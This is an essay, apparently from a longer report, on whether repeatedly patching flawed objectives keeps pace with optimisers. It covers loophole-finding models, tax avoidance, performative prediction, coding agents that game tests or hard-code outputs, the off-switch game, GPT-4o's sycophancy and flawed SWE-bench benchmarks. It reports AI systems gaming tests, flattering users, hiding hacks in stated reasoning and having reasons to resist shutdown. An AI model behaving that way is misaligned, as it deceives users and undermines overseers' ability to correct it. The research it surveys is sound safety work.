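Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, tested repeated patching on simulated regulations. They built 72 environments, including 32 based on real rules with loopholes that regulators or courts later closed, or that lawmakers at least proposed closing. They removed the later amendments and trained a language model to write plans that scored well under the original rules. A second language model worked out what each plan would achieve. Whenever a plan exploited a loophole, the researchers added a plain-language patch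 to the rules, and any later plan that broke a patch received no reward.

By the end of training, the model's plans had covered 61% of the removed amendments, though nobody had told it to look for loopholes. But the same model without this training covered 54% when the researchers drew an equal number of plans from it, with no patches. Many of these loopholes may have been described in text the model had already learned from, so the rediscoveries are weaker evidence about patching than the 61% alone would suggest.

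When the researchers continued for 100 rounds in five of the environments, the model kept finding new loopholes throughout. In the credit card and drug patent environments, later plans adapted to the wording of the patches but kept the same underlying exploit. Many patches had described how an exploit looked without changing what made it work. The researchers also tried multiplying the penalties in the scoring rules by up to 20. The model then took longer to find its first loophole but still found most of the historical ones.

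The number of loopholes doesn't measure how much damage they do. Most environments reached their highest score early, and many of the later exploits scored low. Also, a language model wrote the patches, and a legislator might write better ones. Liu and colleagues present the results as evidence that the mechanism exists and don't estimate its cost in real economies.

One of their cases follows the history of American rules on generic drugs. Like Congress in 2003, the first patch in the simulation closed a loophole that let a drug company obtain several 30-month delays to a competitor's approval. The next patches limited payments to competitors for staying out of the market, which the Supreme Court ruled in 2013 could be challenged under competition law. Later patches resembled bills that Congress still hasn't passed.

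### The proxy treadmill

Yudkowsky points out that something similar happens when a government outlaws a profitable practice and businesses adopt another that barely complies, though he thinks people make poor analogies for mathematical algorithms. John, Caldwell and colleagues (2023), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, describe such cycles in institutions and biology. They use the term *proxy treadmill*, borrowed from McCoy and Haig, for an arms race between a regulator that selects on a proxy and the agents it selects.

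Their central example comes from early pregnancy. Mothers' bodies originally used luteinising hormone as a sign that an embryo was viable. Embryos evolved a hormone that mimics it, which made weaker embryos more likely to survive and the signal less informative. Over many generations, embryos came to produce enormous amounts of the hormone, and mothers' bodies came to require that much. The hormone's structure also changed so that it lasted longer in the blood. Natural selection can produce all of these changes without anyone planning them.

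John and colleagues expect a treadmill to make the system unstable, because each response creates a new opening. They also expect the proxy to escalate, as when universities demand more publications, and to become more elaborate as the regulator adds new measures, much as a designer adds patches. A regulator that leaves the treadmill on its own can end up worse off. When Princeton University tried to stop grade inflation by itself, no other university followed, students began to rank Princeton lower, and it eventually gave up the policy.

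Some proxies avoid the treadmill of repeated gaming and revision. Some of these inflate and then stabilize, though they give the regulator less information than before. Others resist inflation because they have a direct causal link to the goal. John and colleagues also stress that proxy failure is often only partial, so revision may have helped even when it had to be repeated many times.

### Tax avoidance in Britain

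British tax law shows how this can happen over many years. Tax avoidance means using the law to gain an advantage that Parliament never intended, and it isn't a crime. Specialist firms called promoters design and sell avoidance schemes. In 2004 the government began requiring promoters to disclose certain kinds of scheme to HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, so that it could close loopholes sooner.

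According to the National Audit Office's *Tax avoidance* (2012), promoters had disclosed 2,289 schemes by the spring of 2012, and Parliament had made 93 changes to the law to tackle avoidance. New disclosures fell from 607 in 2005–06 to 131 in 2011–12, levelling off at more than a hundred a year. Many of the new schemes were variations on earlier ones, and the auditors found no evidence that people were using schemes less.

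One family of schemes created artificial losses in a partnership, often one that invested in films, and the members set the losses against their other income. HMRC identified 82 variants. After the law changed in March 2007, promoters developed schemes that claimed tax relief on interest payments instead. By the summer of 2012 these had about 900 users, and HMRC estimated that £1.1 billion of tax was at risk. The National Audit Office warned that narrow changes to the law could create new opportunities for avoidance. Other opportunities came from new tax reliefs and from court rulings that went against HMRC.

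The government then tried broader measures. In 2013 it introduced a general rule against abusive schemes. From 2014 HMRC could require people to pay the disputed tax while the dispute was still going on. Previously they had kept the money until HMRC proved that their scheme didn't work, which could take many years. HMRC's *Use of marketed tax avoidance schemes in the UK (2018 to 2019)* gives estimates for the years before and after:

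| | 2013–14 | 2018–19 |
|---|---|---|
| Tax lost to schemes sold to individuals | £1.3 billion | £0.6 billion |
| Individuals involved | 22,000 | 30,000 |
| Employers involved | 6,000 | 2,000 |
| Share of schemes that disguised pay | 60% | 98% |
| Share of schemes that used artificial losses | 35% | 1% |

The amount of tax lost to avoidance fell by more than half, but avoidance continued in a different form. Schemes based on artificial losses almost disappeared, and promoters concentrated on disguised pay. In a typical scheme, a worker receives a small salary and a large "loan" that nobody expects her to repay. The government had legislated against disguised pay in 2011, according to HMRC, and in 2017 the Supreme Court ruled that money paid into a trust to fund such loans was taxable. Promoters kept selling the schemes, and some now called the money a grant, a salary advance or an annuity.

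The tax lost to marketed avoidance schemes kept falling for a while. HMRC's *Use of marketed tax avoidance schemes in the UK (2019 to 2020)* gives a revised estimate of £0.5 billion for 2018–19. Taxation's *Tax lost to marketed avoidance schemes continues to decline* (2022) reports £0.4 billion for 2020–21, when 31,000 individuals used schemes, 99% of which disguised pay.

It is harder to say how much of the fall came from the new rules. HMRC credits them, but it is judging its own work and has no comparison group. The £0.6 billion figure was a projection. Better data also helped HMRC find individual users earlier, so their number may have risen less than the table suggests. Tax lost per individual works out at about £59,000 in 2013–14 and £20,000 in 2018–19, which fits HMRC's account of a market that had moved from wealthy investors to contractors and agency workers. The state lost less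 money, but people with middling incomes faced unexpected tax bills.

Even so, the upfront payments probably had some effect. HMRC collected more than £3 billion of disputed tax in the first two years, though it may have to return some of that if it loses in court. Demanding payment upfront makes every scheme that HMRC challenges less profitable because it removes their shared benefit of delaying payment, whereas a ban on one kind of film partnership leaves all other schemes as profitable as before.

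### Does the argument apply to AI systems in general?

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, agreed in the comments on Yudkowsky's Arbital page that maximising an explicit goal and adding penalties for bad solutions "looks totally doomed". But he took this as a reason not to build such a system, and thought reasonable developers wouldn't try. He argued that if nobody can define a goal explicitly, developers will have to build a system that doesn't maximise an explicit definition.

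Yudkowsky suggested that his underlying disagreement with Christiano was about what advanced systems would be like. Christiano had in mind designs such as "approval agents", which choose actions that a human overseer would approve of. Yudkowsky suspected that if such a design were specified in more detail, some part of it would still search a rich set of options for a maximum, and the design would then have the same problem.

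The exchange doesn't settle which of them is right. An objective based on approval can still have loopholes. In one case, people rewarded a robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object. Developers also still use ad hoc penalties. In 2026, Baldo and colleagues subtracted them from a learned reward, and their chatbots improved. Patches can evidently be worth adding to current systems, but we can't infer from this whether they would keep working in much more capable ones.

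### Learning what the patches have in common

In *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong suggests a different use for patches. In his example, a cleaning robot knocks over a white vase, so its designer forbids it to break white vases. It then breaks a blue one, then a red one, and she adds a patch each time. Armstrong proposes that the robot should instead treat the patches as examples and infer from them that it shouldn't break any vases. As in inverse reward design, the robot would take what the designer wrote as evidence of what she wants.

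Armstrong hopes this could extend much further. From rules against vacuuming the cat, using bleach on paintings and obeying drunk people, a system might infer that it shouldn't imprison small children. He leaves open whether any set of examples would be varied enough for that. He also asks whether the system might simply learn to manipulate the person who writes the patches.

A reader of his post gave a reason for optimism. Neural networks tend to learn simple patterns before complicated ones, and "don't break vases" is simpler than a list of colours. Another reader replied that the simplest pattern may be the wrong one. If people give rewards by pressing a button, "make people press the button" may fit the evidence better than any description of what they want.

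The experiments on repairing rewards partly support Armstrong. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, whose method learns a correction from people's preferences, ran an extra traffic test with a proxy that left out the reward for vehicle speed. One round of preferences repaired it. However, the cars had the same options before and after the repair, so the test doesn't show whether a learned correction would cover new options. Baldo and colleagues had less success. After they retrained a reward model on known exploits, the new policy mostly found different ones.

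### Permitting instead of forbidding

Yudkowsky suggests allowing a system to use only strategies from "conservative categories", which people have actively approved. A system that may do anything except what its designers have forbidden gains new permissions whenever it gains new abilities. In the drugs example, the restricted system could organise files and tell jokes, but it could not alter brains, even if nobody had thought of that strategy.

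The designer still has to say where the approved categories end. "Helping with the housework" has borderline cases, as "drugging people" does, and an optimiser that gains from stretching a category will tend to find them. A narrow definition reduces the risk, but it also rules out useful methods that nobody has tried. Penalties for moving away from a base policy likewise discourage unfamiliar behaviour, good or bad.

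Harmless actions can also add up to a harmful plan. In one of Liu and colleagues' simulations, the model looked for cheap air fares. It recommended buying a ticket through the traveller's real destination to a city further on and skipping the last flight, which airlines forbid. To make this work, it advised taking only carry-on luggage and leaving the frequent-flyer number off the booking. Travellers do both every day, and designers would probably have approved them. Designers would therefore have to check combinations of actions as well as single ones.

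## When do errors grow faster than corrections?

A designer who keeps patching a proxy gains ground only if each review removes error faster than new error builds up. A simple recursion shows what that requires. It is an illustration, not a published result:

> next error = *g*(1 − *c*) × present error + *n*

The error is the total harm from faults in the proxy, in any convenient unit. Between reviews it grows by a factor *g*, because the optimiser pushes further or finds options that defeat old patches. The review then removes a share *c* of it, and the edits bring in an amount *n* of new error. As long as edits bring in any new error at all, the total stays bounded only if

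> *c* > 1 − 1/*g*

If errors grow by half between reviews, each review has to remove more than a third of them for the total to shrink. If they grow tenfold, each review has to remove more than 90%. In the table, the error starts at 10, and each review removes half of it and adds 1 unit.

| Reviews completed | Error when *g* = 1.5 | Error when *g* = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 8.5 | 13.5 |
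| 2 | 7.4 | 17.9 |
| 5 | 5.4 | 38.7 |
| 10 | 4.3 | 126 |

With *g* at 1.5, the error settles at 4, because 0.75 × 4 + 1 = 4. With *g* at 2.5, the existing error grows by a quarter each round, and the edits add more. The designer corrects equally well in both columns. Halving *n* would halve the error's final level in the first column but wouldn't stop the growth in the second. In practice, *g* and *c* would change from round to round and differ between kinds of fault.

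### A proven threshold for retraining

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) proves a threshold of this kind for models that change their own future training data. In the paper's example, a bank predicts that an applicant is likely to default on a loan and charges her a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. The bank then trains its next model on the outcome.

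Write θ for the model's parameters and *D*(θ) for the data that result from using it. Retraining picks the parameters with the lowest average loss, a measure of prediction error, on the data that the present model produced. A model is *performatively stable* if retraining on its own data returns the same model. Retraining is sure to converge to a single stable model if

> ε < γ/β

The three constants describe the data and the loss:

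- ε, the *sensitivity*, is the most that the data can move for each unit of change in the parameters. The distance between two sets of data is the least average distance that the points must travel to turn one set into the other.
- β, the *joint smoothness*, is the fastest rate at which the slope of the loss can change as the parameters or the data change.
- γ, the *strong convexity*, is the least amount by which the loss curves upwards around its minimum.

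If the parameters change by one unit, the data move by at most ε, so the slope of the loss changes by at most εβ. Because the loss curves upwards by at least γ, its minimum moves by at most εβ/γ. If that ratio is below 1, each round brings the model closer to the stable point, and a ratio of 0.5 at least halves the distance.

Perdomo and colleagues also give a case that diverges. The loss is the squared error, which makes β and γ equal and the threshold 1, and using a model with parameter θ produces an outcome of 1 + εθ. Retraining sets the parameter equal to the latest outcome:

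> next θ = 1 + ε × present θ

This is the recursion above, with ε replacing *g*(1 − *c*) and *n* = 1. If the parameter starts at 0 and ε = 0.5, it goes to 1, 1.5 and 1.75 and approaches 2. If ε = 1.5, it goes to 1, 2.5, 4.75 and 8.1 and keeps rising. The second case has a stable point at −2, but retraining moves the model away from it unless the model starts exactly there.

A process can also fail by going back and forth. In another of their examples, the outcome is 1 if the prediction is below a half and 0 otherwise, so retraining alternates between predicting 1 and predicting 0. A traffic forecast could behave like this if every driver avoided the road it predicted would be busy.

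The condition is stricter than necessary in many real cases. Perdomo and colleagues simulated a lender whose applicants adjusted three features, such as their number of open credit lines, to look less risky. Retraining settled within a few rounds when applicants responded weakly and diverged when they responded strongly. A version that changed the model by one small step per round also settled when responses were weak, although none of the settings met the theoretical condition for it.

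Neural networks generally don't have strongly convex losses, and the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) confirms that the guarantee no longer holds if any of the conditions fails. We therefore can't use the theorem to determine whether retraining a chatbot's reward model will settle.

### A stable point can be a bad one

In a version of another example from Perdomo and colleagues, a coin lands heads 70% of the time when the forecast is 50%, and each percentage point added to the forecast raises the chance of heads by 0.2 points. Retraining settles on a forecast of 75%, which matches the actual chance of heads and has an average squared error of 0.1875. A forecast of 83% is too high, because the coin then lands heads about 77% of the time, but its average squared error is only 0.183 because the higher forecast makes the coin more predictable.

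The difference is small here, and Perdomo and colleagues prove that the stable and best models are close together whenever ε is small enough. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that the only stable model can be the worst one. For example, let the loss be θ²/2 − *z*θ, where *z* is the data, and suppose that using the model sets *z* to 0.75θ. Both β and γ equal 1, so the process meets the condition for convergence, and each retraining multiplies θ by 0.75. Starting from 1, θ falls to 0.75, then 0.56, and approaches 0.

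Once the data have responded, the loss is −0.25θ². It rises from −0.25 to −0.14 to −0.08 and approaches 0, its highest possible value. Yet every retraining lowers the loss on the data available at the time, so the developer would see an improvement at each step and the process settling down, while the results got steadily worse.

Even the best point in this theory is only the one with the lowest loss. A bank that cared most about accurate predictions could reduce its errors by making its customers' lives more predictable, whether or not that helped them.

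### More capable optimisers

Early evidence suggested that more capable optimisers raise *g*, sometimes abruptly. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents on nine faulty proxies in simulations of traffic, a pandemic, diabetes treatment and an Atari game. They varied the size of the agents' networks and, in some cases, the length of training, the precision of the agents' actions or the quality of their information. Under five of the proxies, the true reward fell as the agents became more capable, and under four of those five it dropped sharply at a threshold.

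One of Pan and colleagues' traffic proxies was average speed, which also led Laidlaw and colleagues' simulated cars to block the slip roads. Small neural networks merged a car onto the motorway, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Only networks above a certain size stopped the car on the slip road. A designer who had reviewed only the smaller networks would have seen nothing wrong. She might have noticed the problem by checking the correlation between the proxy and the true reward, which was negative here. But Pan and colleagues found no other negative correlations, and reward hacking also occurred where the correlation was positive.

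The other four proxies did not cause this damage. In the Atari game, larger networks trained on a proxy that rewarded surviving while shooting as little as possible flew better and scored higher. The networks were also tiny by today's standards, and the researchers never revised a proxy after seeing the result.

Newer results on language models are mixed. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 30 tasks, ranging from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, but not a second set of tests that used those features in combination. Every model passed nearly all the visible tests but scored lower on the hidden ones, and the drop was smaller for stronger models.

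But the gap grew with task size. Its 90th percentile rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution. Size explained only about a fifth of the variation. The measure also counts honest mistakes as reward hacking, which may be part of why models that are weaker at programming did worse. If more capable models make fewer errors on a given task, but people respond by giving them much larger tasks, the total error could rise or fall.

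*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found no significant trend over time in how often models gamed programming tests, though Anthropic's reasoning models did so less as they became more capable. The researchers couldn't rule out that the behaviour had moved to harder tasks than those in their fixed set. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) provides some support for this possibility, since models that almost never cheated on its standard tasks cheated more on harder versions.

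Training matters as well as capability. Thaman compared two DeepSeek models with the same initial training. The one whose later training relied on reinforcement learning exploited its tests in 13.9% of runs, and the other in 0.6%. Their later training also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), training on a faulty reward raised the visible score without improving hidden safety performance. This held for models of up to 14 billion parameters and under several changes to the training method. Those changes left the faulty reward in place, so the results don't show what revising it would have achieved.

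### Slow or absent detection

The share of error that a review removes, *c*, is the share of faults found multiplied by the share of those that the designer repairs. Finding 60% and repairing 80% of them gives a *c* of 0.48. Longer gaps between reviews raise *g*. If errors grow by half in a month, they grow by a factor of 2.25 in two months, and the share that each review has to remove rises from 33% to 56%. A designer who removes half the error at each review can therefore keep up with its growth if reviews are monthly, but not if they happen every two months. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's guarantee similarly requires reviews to keep pace with the optimiser.

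Pan and colleagues tried to detect bad policies automatically by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy. They tested three detectors on five groups of policies. Each detector did poorly on at least one group, where it had less than a 60% chance of rating a random bad policy as more suspicious than a random acceptable one (guessing would give 50%).

Detection of crude cheating has since become much better, at least in code. Gabor and colleagues asked language models to judge programs that two coding agents had written. On 290 submissions for well-posed problems, GPT-5's only known mistake was flagging one legitimate program. People reviewed the submissions that at least one automatic check had flagged but only spot-checked the rest, so some cheating may have gone undetected.

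Some faults are also easy to repair once found. In one of Thaman's tasks, a model had to search a large log for certain entries. It listed the files in its workspace, found one that already held the answers and copied them. When he removed that file, the same model solved the task honestly. Simple fixes like this reduced exploits across the benchmark by 87.7%, from roughly 6.5% of runs to 0.8%, without lowering the success rate.

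If reviewers could remove that share of the error every time, they could keep up with errors that grew eightfold between reviews. But Thaman's measures dealt with weaknesses he had built into the tasks, and his software detected exploits by fixed rules. He checked 50 runs that the software had passed and found no exploits, though he warns that future models may find methods the rules don't cover.

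### Judges who cannot assess the work

More review doesn't help if the judge can't tell good work from bad. Wang and colleagues point out that a flawed evaluator may give a valid proof and a fabricated argument the same score. In that case, *c* is zero for fabricated arguments, no matter how many reviews take place.

In Gabor and colleagues' results, GPT-5 disagreed with human reviewers about cheating more often when the standard was unclear. Nine of the 154 problems had tests that rejected some valid answers or contradicted the instructions. GPT-5 disagreed with the reviewers on four of 18 submissions for those problems, compared with one of 290 for the others. The reviewers thought most of its answers in these cases were defensible, so people could also reasonably disagree about what counted as cheating.

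An average value of *c* can hide this problem. Suppose errors grow by half between reviews, edits add none, and judges can recognise half of the initial errors. At each review, they remove 80% of the errors they can recognise and none of the rest.

| Reviews completed | Recognisable faults | Unrecognisable faults | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| 1 | 15 | 75 | 90 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 112.5 | 117 |
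| 3 | 1.4 | 168.8 | 170 |

The first review removes 40% of the total error, more than the required third, so the total falls. After that, the total rises without limit. The judges see only the error in the table's second column, which falls by 70% every round.

### Edits that create new faults

In the original recursion, edits add a fixed amount of error, but a large correction may do more damage than a small one. Suppose the error doubles between reviews and each review removes 60% of it, which is more than the half needed to offset the doubling. If the edits put back a fifth of what they removed, the net reduction is only 48%, and the error grows by 4% a round.

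An AlphaEvolve user complained that edits destroyed other parts of an evaluation function, but didn't say how often this happened. Zhao and colleagues studied repeated repairs more closely, though in programs rather than objectives. Their agents alternated between running the visible tests and editing the code for many steps. The typical gap between visible and hidden test results never disappeared, and the largest gaps often widened as the work went on. The researchers suggest that agents added a separate fix for each failing feature and neglected the features' shared structure. In the most extreme case, an agent asked to write a compiler produced 2,900 lines that looked up the right output for each test.

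A designer who patches a proxy one observed fault at a time could make the same mistake, especially if she, like the agents, checks the result only against the faults she already knows.

### Harm that cannot be undone

In the recursion, a later review could remove any error. Perdomo and colleagues similarly assume that using the same model at two different times produces the same data. If a bank brought back last year's model, for example, it would have to get last year's applicants back too, so no customer could have gone bankrupt in the meantime.

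When some harm is permanent, keeping the error bounded isn't enough. Suppose each unit of error adds a 0.25% chance per round of a disaster that ends the process. At the settled level of 4, the chance is 1% per round, or about 40% over 50 rounds. The designer would have to keep reducing the error or run fewer rounds in which the system could do such harm.

Testing in a simulation can remove some of this risk. Pan and colleagues' larger networks could strand any number of simulated passengers without harming real people, and the researchers could then change the network and start again.

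### Systems that influence or resist their correctors

Some systems affect the judgements that are supposed to correct them. Perdomo and colleagues note that recommendations shape what people like, so a website that trains its software on users' ratings may partly be measuring tastes that the software created. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) describes a system whose answers are hard for people to judge, so their feedback stops being useful. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) reports findings that a model's stated reasoning can leave out a reward hack or present it as legitimate.

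A system might also resist correction directly. *The Off-Switch Game*, a 2017 paper by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, models when a robot would let a person switch it off. The robot's goal is to satisfy the person's preferences, but it is uncertain what they are. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide.

Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that its plan is worth 10 to the person and a 40% chance that it is worth −8. Acting at once has an expected value of 6 − 3.2 = 2.8, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the person knows which case is true and stops only bad plans, proposing the plan has an expected value of 6, because a bad plan would be stopped and be worth 0 instead of −8. The robot therefore has a reason to leave the off switch alone.

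The robot has less reason to ask first if people make mistakes. If the person chooses wrongly with probability *q*, proposing the plan is worth 6 − 9.2*q*, which is better than acting at once only when *q* is below about 35%. The reason also weakens as the robot becomes more confident. If it thinks the plan is 99% likely to be good, it gains from asking only when the person errs less than about 0.8% of the time. Many rounds of correction could make a robot that confident. This would do no harm if it had learned the right objective, but if an error remained, the robot would have little reason to accept another correction.

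Neth replied in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025) with two further reasons why an AI system might not defer. First, it might not value learning. The argument that free information can't make a decision worse assumes that the system maximises expected value, and some other ways of handling risk can lead an agent to refuse free information. Second, even a system that values learning might doubt that the person's decision would reveal her actual preferences. Both reasons challenge the claim that uncertainty is enough to make a system accept correction, but they leave open whether a developer could train a system to accept it in some other way.

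### The dispute over iterative design

Engineers usually build something, see what goes wrong and fix it. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth accepts that this process would probably be enough for AI if it kept working. He concludes that people who want to prevent a catastrophe should concentrate on the cases where it fails. A system might become powerful too quickly for anyone to try again, behave well until it could no longer be stopped, or have a problem that nobody notices. Training on human feedback worries him because it rewards whatever looks good to the raters, and so tends to leave the faults they can't see.

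This argument is about where to direct effort, not how likely the loop is to fail. Someone could accept all of it and still expect most faults to be visible and fixable.

Christiano describes a slower breakdown in *What Failure Looks Like* (2019). AI makes it much easier to achieve what people can measure, such as fewer reported crimes, than what they want, such as fewer crimes. People notice some of the resulting problems and improve the measures, which helps for a time. Eventually, the many systems and organisations that do well by the existing measures resist changes to them. In the essay's second half, some AI systems learn to seek influence for its own sake, and a shock such as a war sets off a chain of failures from which people can't recover. He also warns that if people are good at fixing small failures, they may never experience a medium-sized one that would persuade them to make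 greater sacrifices to address the problem.

The case for gradual deployment starts from the same uncertainty. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023) argues that releasing increasingly capable systems one after another gives institutions time to adapt and lets developers learn from experience, so less depends on getting a single attempt right. Christiano partly agrees in *Where I Agree and Disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He accepts that one critical attempt may have to succeed, but he expects researchers to learn a great deal from experiments and failures before it.

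The experiments give each side some support. Thaman's simple repairs removed most of the exploits they targeted, which is consistent with the case for learning from small failures. In Pan and colleagues' traffic experiments, the smaller networks' driving showed no sign of what the larger ones would do. But a developer could have trained the larger network in a simulator before deploying it, so a sudden threshold is most dangerous when the first system to cross it is already in use.

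Both sides agree that people can usually repair a fault they have seen and survived. They disagree about whether the most serious faults will first appear in weaker systems, in a form people recognise and early enough to correct. Advocates of gradual deployment assume that enough of them will, while Wentworth and Christiano describe ways in which some would not. Small failures, including the incidents at AI developers in 2025 and 2026, are useful warnings only to the extent that they resemble the larger ones. Slower deployment reduces *g* and leaves time for more reviews, but it doesn't raise *c* for a fault that nobody can recognise.

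## What has repeated correction achieved at AI developers?

AI developers revise the objectives of their commercial systems several times a year, and some have described in detail what went wrong. In each case, the useful questions are what the proxy omitted, how anyone noticed, what the developer changed, and whether the fault came back in another form. Most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves, which choose what to publish.

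### A chatbot that flattered its users

OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models by reinforcement learning on several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The company decides how much weight each signal gets. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The update also changed how the model drew on users' feedback, its memory and newer data.

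OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. The new model was *sycophantic*, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered people, but also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see the problem. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

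The feedback buttons record whether someone likes an answer now, but not how it affects them later. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, a problem similar to YouTube's early trouble with clicks. Its second account gives a more specific explanation. Each change to the model had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

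For example, suppose the primary signal gives a frank answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while a signal that favours agreement gives the frank answer 5 and the flattering one 9.

| Weight on primary signal | Weight on signals favouring agreement | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 8 | 6 |
| 80% | 20% | 7.4 | 6.6 |
| 60% | 40% | 6.8 | 7.2 |

A single change that moves 20% of the weight leaves the frank answer ahead of the flattering one, but two such changes together put the flattering answer ahead. A team that tested each change separately would therefore approve both.

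Like the proxy, the tests that decided OpenAI's launches did not measure sycophancy, though staff had discussed the risk for some time. Before a launch, OpenAI tries a new model on a small number of users and compares their responses, including their use of the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Those users liked the update, and the automated test results also looked good. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway and later called that the wrong decision.

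Restoring the old model removed the new signal but did not fix it. The longer-term changes were mostly to how OpenAI checks models before launch. The company said it would add tests for sycophancy, try some updates on volunteers first, and let concerns about personality, reliability or deception block a launch even when it could not measure them exactly. The software developer Willison (2025), who had criticised OpenAI's first account as thin, compared the second to a good engineering report on a system failure. But the second account is still OpenAI's own, and the company called its view of the causes an early assessment.

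Both accounts appeared within days of the rollback, so they can't show whether sycophancy returned to ChatGPT. Sycophancy remained common enough in language models that other researchers kept working on it. For example, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) described an automated agent that reduced sycophancy, political bias and one kind of jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round a model's safety training).

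### Three versions of a coding benchmark

Benchmarks are proxies for ability, and faults in them can mislead a developer about which research to pursue and which models are safe to release. OpenAI has revised or replaced its preferred coding benchmark twice and published its findings each time.

The original, SWE-bench, dates from 2023. Each task comes from a problem that somebody reported and fixed in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model is given the report and the code from before the fix, and has to edit the code to solve the problem. It passes if the edited code passes hidden tests of the fix and the project's other features still work.

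OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains why the company and SWE-bench's creators revised the benchmark. Many of its bug reports were vague, and many of its tests rejected correct repairs. One report described a setting that the software ignored, but the test required a warning message with particular wording that the report never mentioned. OpenAI had 93 programmers screen 1,699 tasks, three to a task, and discarded any task in which at least one of the three found a serious flaw. This removed 68.3% of the tasks, and 500 of the rest became SWE-bench Verified.

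GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% to 33.2%. Scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, so easier tasks don't fully explain the increase. This is good evidence that the first revision made the benchmark a better measure.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported that the original fault had survived. OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that one of its models, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and OpenAI concluded that 59.4% were materially flawed. Of the audited tasks, 35.5% had tests that required irrelevant details, such as a particular function name, and 18.8% had tests for features that the description didn't mention. The audited tasks were more likely than the others to be faulty because o3 had struggled with them. Even so, the flawed ones make up at least 82 of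 the benchmark's 500 tasks, or 16% of a set in which three reviewers had approved each task.

The audit also found that contamination had grown since 2024. The tasks and their solutions were public, and models had been trained on some of them. For certain tasks, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could all reproduce the original repair or exact details of the problem. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, its written reasoning included an option name from later release notes that the hidden tests required. OpenAI had warned in 2024 that such contamination was likely.

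OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a set of longer tasks in several programming languages. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, also announced in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* that it would track models on the benchmark to get a clearer signal. The best score on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

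In July 2026 OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. For its paper *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated them, and a researcher made the final judgement that 200 were broken. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of tasks overall are broken.

| Benchmark | Main faults OpenAI found | Share with faults | What followed |
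|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Vague descriptions, tests that rejected correct repairs | 68.3% of 1,699 screened | Replaced by SWE-bench Verified |
| SWE-bench Verified | Tests that rejected correct repairs, solutions in training data | At least 59.4% of 138 difficult tasks | Dropped in February 2026 |
| SWE-bench Pro | Overly strict or lenient tests, vague or misleading descriptions | About 30% of 731 | Recommendation withdrawn in July 2026 |

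The falling percentages don't show steady improvement, because the methods differed. In the first screening, a single reviewer could reject a task. The second audit covered only difficult tasks, and the third used a filter to choose which tasks to examine closely.

Lenient tests, a less familiar fault, let incomplete repairs pass. If every broken task in SWE-bench Pro had rejected correct work, an honest model could have scored only about 70%, yet the best score was ten points higher. Some models must have passed broken tasks through lenient tests, good guesses or prior knowledge of the answers. OpenAI found contamination much rarer in SWE-bench Pro than in SWE-bench Verified. But according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions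 from the projects' records of past changes.

Each new version improved in some way, but strict tests and vague descriptions kept returning because the tasks came from the same kind of source. Programmers had written the tests to check one particular change, often after long discussions that the model never saw. Filtering removed bad tasks but didn't change how tasks were created. OpenAI now favours benchmarks that experienced programmers write for the purpose, which would address that cause but cost much more.

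OpenAI preferred SWE-bench Verified for about eighteen months and recommended SWE-bench Pro for about five months. Benchmarks could be losing their usefulness faster, since scores now rise faster, or developers could be finding flaws sooner. OpenAI says its models can now inspect tasks in a depth that was recently too expensive, so the progress that makes a benchmark less useful also helps people check it.

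### When an exploit spreads to other behaviour

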